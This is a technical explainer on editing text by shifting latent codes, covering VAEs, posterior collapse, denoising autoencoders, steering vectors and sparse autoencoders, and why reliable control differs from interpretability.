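# Steering text generation through a learned latent space, and why control is not the same as interpretability

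## What it means to edit a sentence through its latent code

In latent-space text editing, a neural network turns a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers), someone shifts the vector, and the network turns the result back into words. A good shift changes "The food is bland but the waiter was kind" to "The food is delicious and the waiter was kind". Researchers began doing this around 2015 with networks they built for the purpose. Since about 2023, they have also shifted the internal vectors of large language models while those models write.

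A sentence's latent code is the vector that represents it. The latent space is the set of all possible codes, together with the distances and directions between them.

If adding a vector reliably makes reviews positive, that vector may be where the network stores positive sentiment, but the edit's success doesn't prove it. A vector can produce reliable edits or have a clear meaning without doing both.

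### From a sentence to a vector and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a code. Its encoder maps a sentence x to a vector z, the code, and its decoder generates a sentence from z word by word. Training adjusts both parts so that the decoder gives the original sentence a high probability given that sentence's code. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) adopted this design in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* because the standard recurrent language model of the time predicted each word from the previous word and a running internal state, and had no vector for the whole sentence.

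A model that can reproduce sentences from their codes can't necessarily edit them by changing those codes. Bowman and colleagues used an ordinary autoencoder to encode "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal", then decoded points on the path between the two codes. One point decoded to "horses are to buy any animal". Shifting a sentence's code to edit it can likewise land in a region that decodes to nonsense. To fix this, they used a variational autoencoder, which is trained to keep codes close to a fixed probability distribution so that the space between them decodes to plausible text.

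A large language model has no separate encoder, but its hidden states can serve as a latent code. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model maps tokens (words or pieces of words) to vectors, transforms those vectors through many layers, and projects the last ones back into probabilities for the next token. The vectors along the way are the hidden states. For any layer in the middle, the layers before it act as the encoder and the layers after it act as the decoder.

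A language model's hidden states correspond only loosely to an autoencoder's latent code. A language model has a hidden state for every token at every layer, so the experimenter must choose one to represent the text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses the state at the last token, at a layer a little before the middle of the network. A language model also continues a text, whereas an autoencoder reproduces it. To edit a sentence with a language model, the experimenter therefore puts the sentence in the prompt, asks for a new version, and shifts the hidden states while the model writes.

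### The basic edit

In both settings the edit is one addition, followed by decoding:

z′ = z + αv

Here z is the code of the original sentence, v is the direction, a vector that should correspond to the wanted change, and the step size α sets how much of v to add. The decoder receives z′ = z + αv instead of z.

In *Educating Text Autoencoders*, Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) computed v as a mean-difference vector. They averaged the codes of 100 past-tense sentences and of 100 present-tense sentences separately, then subtracted one average from the other. The two groups did not have to contain matching sentences, and the autoencoder had seen no tense labels in training. With this vector, their best model turned "i enjoy hanging out in their hookah lounge" into the same sentence with "enjoyed". Human judges rated the change of tense as successful in about 45% of the applicable test sentences.

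The same recipe can change a sentence's sentiment, and the result depends on the step size. A step of 1 turned "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy" into "the food is tremendous and fresh", a step of 1.5 gave "the food is sensational and fresh", and a step of 2 gave "the food is gigantic". Over the whole test set, a sentiment classifier classified 36% of the edits as having the target sentiment at a step of 1 and 92% at a step of 2, but the outputs at a step of 2 shared very little wording with the originals.

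The formula doesn't determine the right value of α, so people search for it. *Unified Generation, Reconstruction, and Representation* (2024) describes trying values from 1 upwards in steps of 0.5 and reporting the best one. In language models, where v is called a steering vector, Sadeghi and Becker multiply the step by the length of the hidden state, so that a given α produces the same relative push in models whose hidden states differ greatly in length.

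### Reading a code with probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict some property of a text from its code or hidden state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limits. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts that the property is present if the total is high. A probe that scores well shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the decoder uses it.

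The weights of a linear probe also form a vector that can serve as v, but they can steer poorly even when the probe classifies well. Suppose codes have two coordinates, and positive reviews average one unit higher than negative ones on both. The first coordinate also varies a lot among reviews of the same sentiment, while the second hardly varies. A good probe will put almost all its weight on the second coordinate because it is more reliable. Adding the probe's weights to a code will then move the second coordinate and leave the first nearly unchanged, although positive reviews differ from negative ones in both. Sadeghi and Becker tested three language models and found, for truthfulness and for sentiment, that the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best for steering. Directions closer to the mean difference steered better.

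A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from a different idea. It assumes that a hidden state is a weighted sum of many "feature vectors", a picture that Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write as x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ. Most of the weights are zero for any one text, and there can be more features than the vector has dimensions. An SAE tries to recover this sum. Despite its name, its input is a hidden state rather than a sentence. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, it computes

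a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

where x̂ is the reconstructed hidden state and σ is a function that keeps the entries of a from going negative and helps to set most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is one direction from the learned list, and the matching entry of a is the amount of that direction in the text. Such a direction, with its amount, is an SAE feature. The lists are long: Arad and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 features on Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google.

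Building the list of features requires no labels, so nobody knows in advance what any of them stands for. People usually describe a feature afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. Any column of W_dec can also serve as v in the basic edit.

### Control success and interpretability

An edit has control success when it changes the intended attribute and preserves the rest of the content and the fluency. Arad and colleagues similarly say that steering should be a minimal change that keeps the text coherent. If the goal is to turn a sentence about food into praise, "The food is gigantic" fails because it isn't praise, and a fluent compliment about the parking fails because it changes the subject. Judging control success requires only the text before and after the edit, not an account of what v is.

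A direction v is interpretable when a short description correctly predicts both when v is present in a text and what moving along v does. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue for requiring both. In one of their examples, a feature was active mainly in sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it made the model write about war. A label based on only the inputs or only the outputs would have missed one of these topics. Together, they suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

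The claim that a linear probe can measure a concept is separate from the claim that adding a vector can modify it, and each needs its own evidence. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They add that such claims are well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept.

People also use "interpretable" in a different sense, to describe a whole space whose distances, clusters and axes match differences in meaning. In such a space, similar sentences get nearby codes, and sentences of different kinds occupy different regions. Neither one good direction nor accurate reconstruction guarantees this. Shen and colleagues examined an autoencoder that could reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly, yet the five nearest neighbors of "my waitress katie was fantastic, attentive and personable" included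 "the crab po boy was also bland and forgettable". Even when nearby codes have similar meanings, the individual coordinates may not be meaningful. Yu and colleagues note that single dimensions of a language model's hidden states have no straightforward match with features that people would recognize.

### Four possible cases

There are four cases, depending on whether the edit succeeds and whether the change to the latent code has a clear meaning. In each invented example below, the goal is to make the blunt request "Send me the file" polite.

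| Case | Texts in which v is strong | Result of the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls and has a clear meaning | Polite requests, and little else | "Could you please send me the file?" |
| Controls without a clear meaning | Polite requests, cake recipes and tennis scores | "Could you please send me the file?" |
| Has a clear meaning but does not control | Texts that have just reached the word "thank" | "Send me you you you." |
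| Neither | A mixture with no common thread | "Send me the tile." |

The "thank" direction is fully interpretable because the description "the last word was 'thank'" predicts both where the direction is strong and that adding it will produce the word "you". But the direction can't be used to make a request polite.

Real directions come close to all four cases. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied a small Gemma model that always wrapped its output in code-block markers when asked for JSON data. They built a vector from the model's output weights, pointing away from the marker and toward the opening brace of clean JSON. The amount of this vector in a hidden state separated the two kinds of output, and adding it removed the markers on every test query. None of 100 random directions of the same size affected the markers, as one would expect of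 directions that neither control nor mean anything in particular.

Control without a clear meaning is the hardest case to recognize, because the edited text looks the same as when the feature has a clear meaning. Arad and colleagues give a possible example. When they amplified one feature by a suitable amount, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but none of the tokens on which the feature was most active were among the hair words it promotes. "Hair" describes what the feature does, but not when it is active. A better description may exist (the feature could be active just before a mention of hair, for instance), but someone would have to propose and test it.

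A feature can be easy to describe but a poor tool for editing. One such feature was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did not steer the text toward the concept, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

Which of these cases a direction falls into can change with the context. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that the same intervention can promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another. Any claim that a direction "controls sentiment" therefore needs to specify the texts, the layer and the step size.

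### A definition that joins the two

Some authors do not separate control from interpretability. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) surveys work on building meaning into the latent spaces of autoencoders and language models. It starts from an interpretable space, with meaningful directions, distances and clusters, and describes controllability as the result of manipulating those structures. Examples include changing "I love this movie" to "I hate this movie" and replacing "animal" with "tiger" in a sentence about living things.

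Steering through interpretable features is a reasonable design goal, because an editor built on structure that people understand should be easier to aim and to repair. But defining control this way excludes directions that edit reliably and have no clear meaning. It also rules out asking whether more interpretable features steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, could test this only because they gave each of their SAEs one score for how well descriptions predict its features and a separate score for how well its features steer.

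*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines interpretability as being able to say why the model produced a prediction, by tracing it to inputs, concepts and training data, and controllability as being able to change the model's behavior by altering its internal concepts. This definition of interpretability is broader than a description of one direction, but it also leaves open whether a model with one property has the other.

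### Who needs which

Someone who only wants to edit text often doesn't need the latent direction to have a clear meaning. A company that softens the tone of its customer emails can read the results, or have a classifier check them, and throw away the bad ones. If the emails are polite and accurate, it doesn't matter to the customer that the direction is also strong in unrelated text, such as recipes.

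Knowing what a direction corresponds to may matter later, when the emails change. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that a method that works still needs further justification, because success on the tested texts does not guarantee success elsewhere, and steering vectors do go wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Knowing what a direction corresponds to would help predict where this will happen. For low-stakes editing, regular checks of the output may be an easier protection.

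For someone who wants to know what a model represents, the edited sentence is only evidence. Joshi and colleagues say that successful steering identifies a "control handle". Saying that the model represents honesty, or has a variable for refusal, makes the further claim that the model uses that direction in its own computation. The vector may instead mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that people who steer models usually assume, without checking, that the model's behavior singles out one direction. If many different vectors would produce the same edit, the edit doesn't show which of them the model uses.

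The opposite mistake is to assume that a variable can control the output because it can be read from the hidden states. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that such a variable may have no causal connection to the output. Galeone and colleagues asked their Gemma model about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a probe separated invented names from real ones without error. But adding the mean-difference vector between the two groups, which seemed likely to make the model decline such questions, made it decline less often and make up more answers.

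## Training an autoencoder whose codes can be moved

Ordinary autoencoder training rewards the decoder only for reproducing each sentence from that sentence's exact code. It doesn't constrain what the decoder produces from points between codes, which is why none of the six points that Bowman and colleagues decoded between the sentences about groceries and horses gives a plausible English sentence.

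Like those six points, an edited code z + αv is almost never the code of a training sentence. For the edit to work, the decoder has to write fluently from codes that did not occur in training. Nearby codes also have to stand for similar sentences, or a small shift will change the whole sentence. A training method can make the decoder fluent on new codes without placing similar sentences near each other.

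### The variational objective

A variational autoencoder (VAE) gives the decoder practice at points around each sentence's code. For each coordinate of the code, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single number. Training draws a code z at random from this Gaussian cloud and asks the decoder to reproduce the sentence x from it. The quantity that training maximizes has two terms:

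J(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the cloud that the encoder assigns to x. The prior, p(z), is a distribution fixed in advance, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The first term, which rewards reconstruction, is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original sentence, averaged over codes drawn from the cloud. The second term subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the cloud is from the prior. J(x) never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the sentence, so the VAE is also a proper language model that can write new sentences from random codes.

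For Gaussians, the KL penalty is a sum over coordinates, and each coordinate contributes

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to the penalty, but it is the same for every sentence and so carries no information. A coordinate with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 carries some information about the sentence and adds about 2.3 to the penalty. Training on reconstruction alone would push the means far apart and the deviations close to zero, turning the VAE back into a plain autoencoder. The penalty pulls the means together and widens the distributions around them, so a point between two sentences is more likely to lie in a region the decoder was trained on.

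The VAE of Bowman and colleagues did produce fluent paths. One went from "he was silent for a long moment" through "it was quiet for a moment" and "it was dark and cold" to "it was my turn", and every sentence was grammatical. Its endpoints were random points in the space, not the groceries and horses sentences used for the plain autoencoder, so the comparison is suggestive but not controlled.

The same model produced fluent text between codes, but it would have been poor at editing because a sentence could lose its content even when its code was not moved. Given "we looked out at the setting sun", it returned "they were laughing at the same time". Its codes mostly recorded the number of words and their parts of speech, with some information about the topic. Sentences with opposite sentiment, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile", could have similar codes.

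### When the decoder stops using the code

During training, a text decoder predicts each word from the code and the correct previous words, and it can often predict well from the previous words alone. The code incurs a KL penalty as soon as it contains any information, and early in training it is too noisy to improve predictions enough to offset that penalty. The encoder therefore tends to learn to output the prior for every sentence, which avoids the penalty, and the decoder works as an ordinary language model.

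This is called posterior collapse. Once it happens, almost no training signal passes from the decoder back to the encoder, so the model stays collapsed. Bowman and colleagues saw it in nearly all straightforward training runs. A collapsed model can't be used to edit sentences, because adding a vector to the code doesn't change the text the decoder produces.

"Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space" proposed two ways to keep the decoder from ignoring the code. KL annealing multiplies the KL penalty by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so that the model learns to store information in the code before the penalty reaches full strength. Word dropout weakens the decoder by replacing some of the previous words with a generic "unknown" token, so that it has to get the missing information from the code.

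Even so, the code contributed little in their results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text. The figures are average negative log-likelihoods on test sentences, so lower is better. The VAE's figures are upper bounds and include the KL cost.

| Decoder | Language model without a code | VAE | KL cost within the VAE's figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses previous words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
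| Sees no previous words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

Without the remedies, the KL term was zero and the VAE matched the plain language model. With them, the code contributed a little to predicting the text, and a substantial amount only when the decoder had no previous words to use.

Later tests of the remedies were discouraging. Shen and colleagues tried word dropout at every strength and never got a reconstruction score above 12.8 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many word sequences two texts share. In *OPTIMUS*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2020) collected earlier Penn Treebank results in which annealing left no active coordinates, which are those whose mean varies noticeably from sentence to sentence. Repeating the annealing several times left five.

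Another option is to keep the KL weight, usually written β, below 1 throughout training. Shen and colleagues found that a VAE with β = 1 collapsed completely on restaurant reviews, and they chose β = 0.15 for their comparisons. But a lower weight makes the clouds narrower and fit the prior less closely, so more of the space may go untrained.

### Perfect reconstruction in a disordered space

Even if the decoder uses the code and reproduces every sentence, the codes can still be in a useless order. Shen and colleagues showed this with an adversarial autoencoder, which doesn't suffer from collapse in the same way. Its encoder maps each sentence to a single point. A third network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the codes of real sentences from random draws from the prior, and the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The codes must therefore look Gaussian as a group, but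 each one can still carry information about its sentence.

They first used artificial data with an obvious structure. They drew five random sequences of 50 zeros and ones, then made 100 variants of each by flipping each digit with probability 0.2, which gave 500 sequences in five clear clusters. An adversarial autoencoder with two-dimensional codes reconstructed all of them perfectly, and its discriminator could not distinguish the codes from samples of the prior. However, a plot of the codes showed the five clusters mixed together.

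The paper's first theorem explains why nothing in training prevents this. It assumes that the encoder can learn any mapping and that the decoder can produce almost any output, except that moving from one code to another can change a sentence's log-probability by at most L times the distance between them. Because the discriminator forces the codes to look like draws from the prior, the theorem treats them as a fixed set of points, and only the assignment of sentences to points can vary. Under these assumptions, the best achievable reconstruction is the same for every one-to-one assignment.

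The reason is that this training objective is symmetric across sentences, treating them only as different symbols. Swapping the codes of two sentences leaves the score unchanged if the decoder also swaps its outputs for them. An orderly arrangement of codes can therefore score the same as a random one, and there are vastly more random arrangements.

Denoising breaks the symmetry by corrupting each sentence before encoding it and training the decoder to return the original. In their main experiments, Shen and colleagues deleted each word with probability 0.3. Their second theorem treats the smallest interesting case, which has two similar sentences about a waiter, two similar sentences about parking, and four codes that also form two close pairs. Corruption turns each sentence into the other one in its pair half the time.

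The decoder now has to divide its probability between the two waiter sentences when given the code of either one. If their codes are neighbors, one smooth output works for both. If each waiter sentence is next to a parking sentence instead, the decoder has to switch topics over a short distance, which the limit L doesn't allow. So the objective is highest when similar sentences have neighboring codes, provided the close codes are close enough compared with the distant ones.

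The third theorem extends this to n sentences in clusters of size K, where corruption can turn a sentence into any member of its cluster with equal probability. For an encoder E, the denoising objective cannot exceed

(1/n²) Σ log sigmoid(L‖E(xᵢ) − E(xⱼ)‖) − log K

where the sum runs over all pairs from different clusters. The log K appears because the decoder can't know which of the K members was the original. Each term in the sum is about −0.69 when two codes coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. An encoder that mixes the clusters therefore has a lower ceiling than one that separates them.

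The theorems set an upper limit but leave out the learning process, so they don't guarantee that training will reach it. On the artificial data, though, the same network separated the five clusters when it was trained on sequences with randomly flipped digits, and it still reconstructed the clean sequences perfectly.

Shen and colleagues used restaurant reviews to test whether sentences with similar wording also had nearby codes in the latent space. For each test sentence, they found the ten others that needed the fewest word changes to match it, relative to length, then counted how many of those ten were among the nearest codes. The denoising model recovered about 1.5 to 2 times as many as the same model without denoising. It placed a sentence about an equally "attentive and personable" manager close to the one about the waitress Katie, instead of the one about the bland po boy.

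This measure somewhat favors the denoising model, because deleting words during training defines similarity in much the same way as counting word changes afterwards. But sentences that differ by only one word, such as "the food was good" and "the food was bad", can be far apart in meaning. Denoising organizes the latent space, and how it does so depends on the type of corruption used. Here the organization was good enough for the tense and sentiment edits described earlier, which the same autoencoder without denoising rarely managed at moderate step sizes.

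### Holes between the codes

Even in a VAE, the clouds of codes for all the training sentences together may leave holes in the latent space. Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019) argued in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision* that this happens with text, and that edits fail because they push codes into the holes. The decoder has never trained on codes from a hole, so its output there is unpredictable.

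A VAE with 80 coordinates was trained on Yelp restaurant reviews, using β = 0.35 and extra encoder training to avoid collapse. The value of one coordinate alone predicted sentiment with about 75% accuracy, while the others did no better than chance. Changing that coordinate was still a poor way to control sentiment, because small shifts rarely changed the sentiment and large shifts lost the content. Pushing it to its extreme turned a complaint about a pizza without toppings into praise for the service.

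Two measurements by Xu and colleagues suggested that the text VAE's latent space had holes. First, they estimated the density of the training codes and used it to check 1,000 test codes before and after the shift. Larger shifts produced less probable codes. They also used a method from topology that groups nearby codes and links groups that overlap. The text VAE's codes formed many separate pieces, however coarse or fine the grouping, while an image VAE's codes formed one connected piece.

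Neither measurement proves that holes cause the bad edits, since a large shift could also fail for other reasons. The remedy they built provides a more direct test. It divides the code into 16 coordinates for broad attributes and 64 for everything else, and requires the mean of the first part to be a weighted average of K learned vectors:

μ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_K e_K

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the permitted means form a simplex, which for K = 3 is a triangle with the learned vectors as its corners. To change the sentiment, the user moves the first part of the code to the positive or the negative corner. Training used no sentiment labels; 10 positive and 10 negative sentences were enough to identify the two corners afterward.

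One penalty keeps the corner vectors perpendicular and equally long. Since no weighted average of such vectors is zero, the KL term for this part of the code can't fall to zero. Another penalty pushes different sentences toward different points, so they fill the triangle and the decoder trains on all of it. In the table, accuracy is the share of edits that a classifier assigned to the target sentiment, and BLEU compares each edit with the original sentence.

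| Model and edit | Accuracy | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VAE, shift of one standard deviation | 27% | 27.9 |
| VAE, shift of two standard deviations | 57% | 11.7 |
| VAE, shift to the extreme value | 88% | 4.6 |
| Simplex model, move to a corner | 60% | 33.7 |
| Simplex model without the spreading penalty | 12% | 49.3 |

At about the same accuracy, the simplex model kept nearly three times as much of the original wording as the VAE. The last row is the best evidence for the explanation, because that model has the same encoder and divided code as the full model, but its sentences no longer cover the triangle and the corners stop working.

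In addition to covering the space, the model had to take the first part of the code from averaged pretrained word vectors. When a recurrent encoder read the raw text instead, all the sentences ended up at one corner. The user can also move only along attributes that the model happens to find. In a separate comparison, an editing system trained with sentiment labels reached 88% accuracy, compared with 67% for the simplex model, with similar BLEU scores.

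### Pretrained encoders and decoders

*AdaVAE*, a 2022 paper on building VAEs from GPT-2, names three defects of text VAEs: collapse, holes and the mismatch between sentences and codes. It belongs to a line of work that tries to reduce these defects by starting from language models already trained on large amounts of text.

Optimus, by Li and colleagues, was the first large VAE of this kind. Its encoder starts from BERT, a model for analyzing text, and its decoder from GPT-2, a model for generating it. One matrix shrinks BERT's summary vector to a small code. Two more feed the code into GPT-2, one as a memory vector that every layer can attend to and the other as an addition to the word embeddings. When Li and colleagues compared the two routes, the memory vector accounted for most of the benefit. After training on about two million Wikipedia sentences, Optimus kept all 32 coordinates of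 the code active on the Penn Treebank.

It also allowed a comparison that Bowman and colleagues had not made, between a VAE and a plain autoencoder with the same architecture and the same two sentences. Between "the little girl plays with the toys" and "there are children watching a train", the VAE generated sentences about children playing in a playground, then watching a play, a show and a circus. The plain autoencoder, which had no KL penalty, generated text about "the miniature train ride", then repeated "the children are watching a playhouse" almost unchanged, then jumped to the final sentence and stayed there.

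Li and colleagues report that the VAE was generally smoother, but they print only this pair. Unlike the groceries path, the pair shows that a plain autoencoder with a pretrained decoder can produce mostly grammatical sentences. Fluent text between two codes was a sign of a well-trained space in 2015, but by 2020 it could simply come from the decoder's pretraining. A gradual change in meaning is a better sign.

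Later systems kept this design but used different encoders and decoders. *LlaMaVAE* (2023) connected a T5-based sentence encoder to the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA through a code of 768 numbers. Training adjusted only LLaMA's input and output layers, and only during the first pass through the data. LangVAE, released in 2025, is a framework for training a VAE that connects a pretrained encoder and decoder of the user's choice. Its companion, LangSpace, contains probes for examining the resulting model. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes two alternatives to the VAE for connecting a latent space to a transformer, one that reshapes the codes with an invertible network and one that picks them from a finite learned list.

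### Recent autoencoders and latent generators

By 2026, reconstruction was nearly solved for texts of a page or two. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (Pathak, Jain and Berg, 2026) turned small Gemma and Qwen language models into autoencoders called LLMAE. LLMAE appends 256 learned tokens to the text and reads the hidden states at those positions about two thirds of the way through the network. The later layers can see these states but not the text, so the states serve as the code. The Qwen version reproduced 97.4% of news documents of up to 1,024 tokens character for character.

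Pathak and colleagues conclude that the midpoint between two of the autoencoder's codes usually recombines phrases from the two texts rather than averaging their meanings. Halfway between a tabby cat with a cup of tea and a golden retriever with a cup of coffee, the decoder wrote about "a tired golden cat" and a cup of coffee. Halfway between arguments for and against bike lanes, it wrote that "safer roads slow emergency injuries". The midpoint between a legal memorandum and a fairy tale gave an ungrammatical mixture of both.

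These codes tolerate noise. In the Gemma version, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every number in the code still gave a BLEU score of 92.7 against the original text. Tolerating noise is therefore separate from having meaningful midpoints. A randomly disturbed code probably still resembles one text much more than any other, while a midpoint resembles two texts equally.

LLMAE has a KL penalty that compares the codes of a whole batch with a Gaussian, whereas an ordinary VAE compares each text's own distribution of codes with one. Like the discriminator in the adversarial autoencoder, this penalty shapes the overall distribution of codes but does little to determine which text gets which code. The freedom that Shen and colleagues described in their first theorem may therefore persist in LLMAE, even though it reconstructs text far better than any model they tested.

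The order of the space matters even more in latent diffusion models. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps to produce a code, which a decoder then turns into text. The generated codes never exactly match those of real sentences, so the decoder always has to handle small errors. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder, the diffusion model and the decoder together, starting from the hidden states of a frozen GPT-2.

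They found that the autoencoder worked better when the decoder reconstructed GPT-2's hidden states instead of the exact words. Recovering exact words from a noisy code requires the encoder to keep all codes well apart, even those of similar texts. With hidden states as the target, two similar texts can have nearby codes, because a blend of their hidden states is nearly right for both. The argument is similar to the one about the two waiter sentences. Points between codes also decoded to more fluent text with this target. The generated texts were much closer to real ones, scoring 82 instead of 15 on Mauve, a measure of similarity between two collections of text on which real text scores 100.

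Meshchaninov and colleagues also ran into a problem similar to posterior collapse. When they included the diffusion objective in the encoder's training from the start, the encoder shrank the codes, which made the diffusion task easy, before it had learned anything useful. They solved this by introducing the objective gradually, much as KL annealing was meant to prevent posterior collapse. All of these changes improve the generation of new text. But they measured smoothness by the fluency of text decoded from points between codes, so their results don't show that shifting a code preserves the content of a particular sentence.

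*AURORA-LM* (2026) imposes a different kind of order by encoding text as a sequence of vectors and letting the decoder use only the first i of them to reconstruct the corresponding opening part of the text. For editing, this would mean that shifting a later vector can't change the words before it, whereas shifting a single vector that encodes the whole sentence could change any word.

### Choosing code size, KL weight, noise and decoder strength

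When a code is too small, the text keeps its topic and structure but loses details. With 64 vectors instead of 256, the Gemma version of LLMAE turned "taking a break" into "taking what break" and garbled a politician's name. When a code is too large for the text, the decoder may continue past the point where the text should end. With 1,024 vectors, the same model did very well on long documents, but its BLEU score on documents under 1,000 characters fell to 67.7, mostly because it added filler at the end. The Qwen version did not have this problem, so the right size depends on the model.

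When a compact code is needed, compressing a good large one may work better than training a small one from the beginning. Trained directly with 64 vectors, the Qwen version reproduced no document exactly. Pathak and colleagues then froze the working 256-vector model and trained a separate network to compress its codes to 64 vectors and expand them again. This reproduced 34% of the documents verbatim, so a failure at a small size doesn't prove that the information can't fit.

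Too high a KL weight causes collapse, in which the KL term falls to zero and different codes decode to the same kind of text. With too low a weight, the model reconstructs sentences well, but text decoded from points between their codes changes abruptly or makes no sense. Optimus balances these problems with a threshold, below which reducing a coordinate's KL term further doesn't lower the training loss. On the Penn Treebank, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 1 more than doubled the information the code carried about the sentence. It also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 23.6 to 35.5.

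The penalty can affect models differently. In LLMAE, adding it cut the share of documents that Gemma reproduced exactly from 54% to 30%. A small extra network that adjusts the codes then raised the share to 71%. With Qwen, the share rose from 93% to 97% when the penalty was added, although that stage also included more training. Unlike Qwen's codes, Gemma's had a few enormous values that the penalty had to reduce, so the range of the codes is worth checking before choosing the penalty's weight.

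Too little or too much noise causes similar failures. Meshchaninov and colleagues varied the noise added to codes before decoding. With a standard deviation of 0.1, reconstruction was easy, but text decoded from points between codes was poor and generated text scored 0.6 on Mauve. At 3, the score was 89. At 4, it fell to 0.4 because the decoder could no longer recover the hidden states and the model produced repetitive text. This setting had the best perplexity, since repetitive text is easy to predict, so perplexity alone is a poor guide for choosing the noise level.

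The decoder's strength is harder to set, because a strong decoder hides faults in the code. If it is too strong for the training objective, it produces fluent sentences unrelated to the input. A decoder that is too weak uses the code but produces worse sentences. When Bowman and colleagues hid all the previous words from their decoder, it produced strings like "hear some of of of". When they kept about three quarters of the previous words, it produced varied and grammatical sentences.

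A strong decoder is using its code if changing the code alters the output more than decoding the same code again does. Pathak and colleagues generated codes for image captions, then decoded each code several times with random word choices. Captions from the same code differed in fewer than 2% of their words on average, while captions from different codes for the same image differed in 83%. In a collapsed model, the two figures would be about the same.

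Training loss is an unreliable guide to any of these choices. It measures how well the decoder predicts the next word when all the previous words are correct, but when generating text, the decoder has to predict from its own earlier output, which may contain errors. In one LLMAE experiment with Gemma, giving the model more trainable parameters cut the loss on unseen documents from 0.083 to 0.012, but the share of documents it reproduced exactly fell from 31% to 0.4%.

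## Steering a frozen language model without training an autoencoder

Every autoencoder described so far needs training before it can turn a code into a sentence. One can instead freeze an existing language model and search for a vector that makes it write a chosen sentence. That vector is the sentence's latent code, and the frozen model is the decoder. In *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) asked whether such vectors exist, leaving aside how to compute them quickly.

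### Searching for a sentence's vector

Their language models were LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. The method adds a vector z to the network's internal state at every step:

h_t = f(h_{t−1} + z, x_t)

Here x_t is the word just read, h is the internal state and f is the trained network, whose weights never change. Because z enters at every word, its information doesn't fade as the sentence goes on.

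To find the vector for a particular sentence, the search starts from a random z. It computes the log-probability that the model gives to the sentence, works out how a small change in each number of z would raise it, and adjusts z accordingly, over and over:

ẑ = argmax_z Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}, z)

This search is sensitive to the choice of optimizer. Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks, found vectors that scored no more than 1 BLEU, so Subramani and colleagues used nonlinear conjugate gradient instead.

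They tested a vector by giving it to the model and generating text with beam search, which keeps several promising partial sentences at each step (here, five) instead of one. They did not give the model the sentence or its length.

The experiments trained small, medium and large LSTMs on 50 million news sentences and tested each on 100 new sentences. The large model's internal state has 4,096 numbers. With a z of that size, it reproduced 99.0% of the tokens in the right place and scored 99.8 BLEU. With a z of 2,048 numbers, it reproduced only 75%. The small model never exceeded 73% with any size of z. Recovery was also nearly perfect for transcripts of TED talks, which read very differently from news.

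### The control with random tokens

A vector that reproduces a sentence might represent what the sentence means, or it might only specify the tokens one after another. To test how many tokens a vector can specify without relying on meaning, Subramani and colleagues ran the same search on sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The large model recovered many of the shorter sequences, but recovery dropped quickly beyond 25 tokens. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), which revisits the experiment, puts the limit of nearly perfect recovery at 28 tokens.

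A random sequence of 28 tokens from a vocabulary of 20,234 contains about 400 bits of information. Grammar and word associations don't help predict any of it, so all of it has to come from the vector. A vector can therefore determine the output completely without using any structure of language.

The 2019 paper draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same experiment. Real sentences were easier to recover than random sequences of the same length, so the vectors must also draw on what the model knows about language. That is right, but the vector for a real sentence still need not represent its meaning. Many real sentences are shorter than 28 tokens, and dictation alone would have been enough to recover those.

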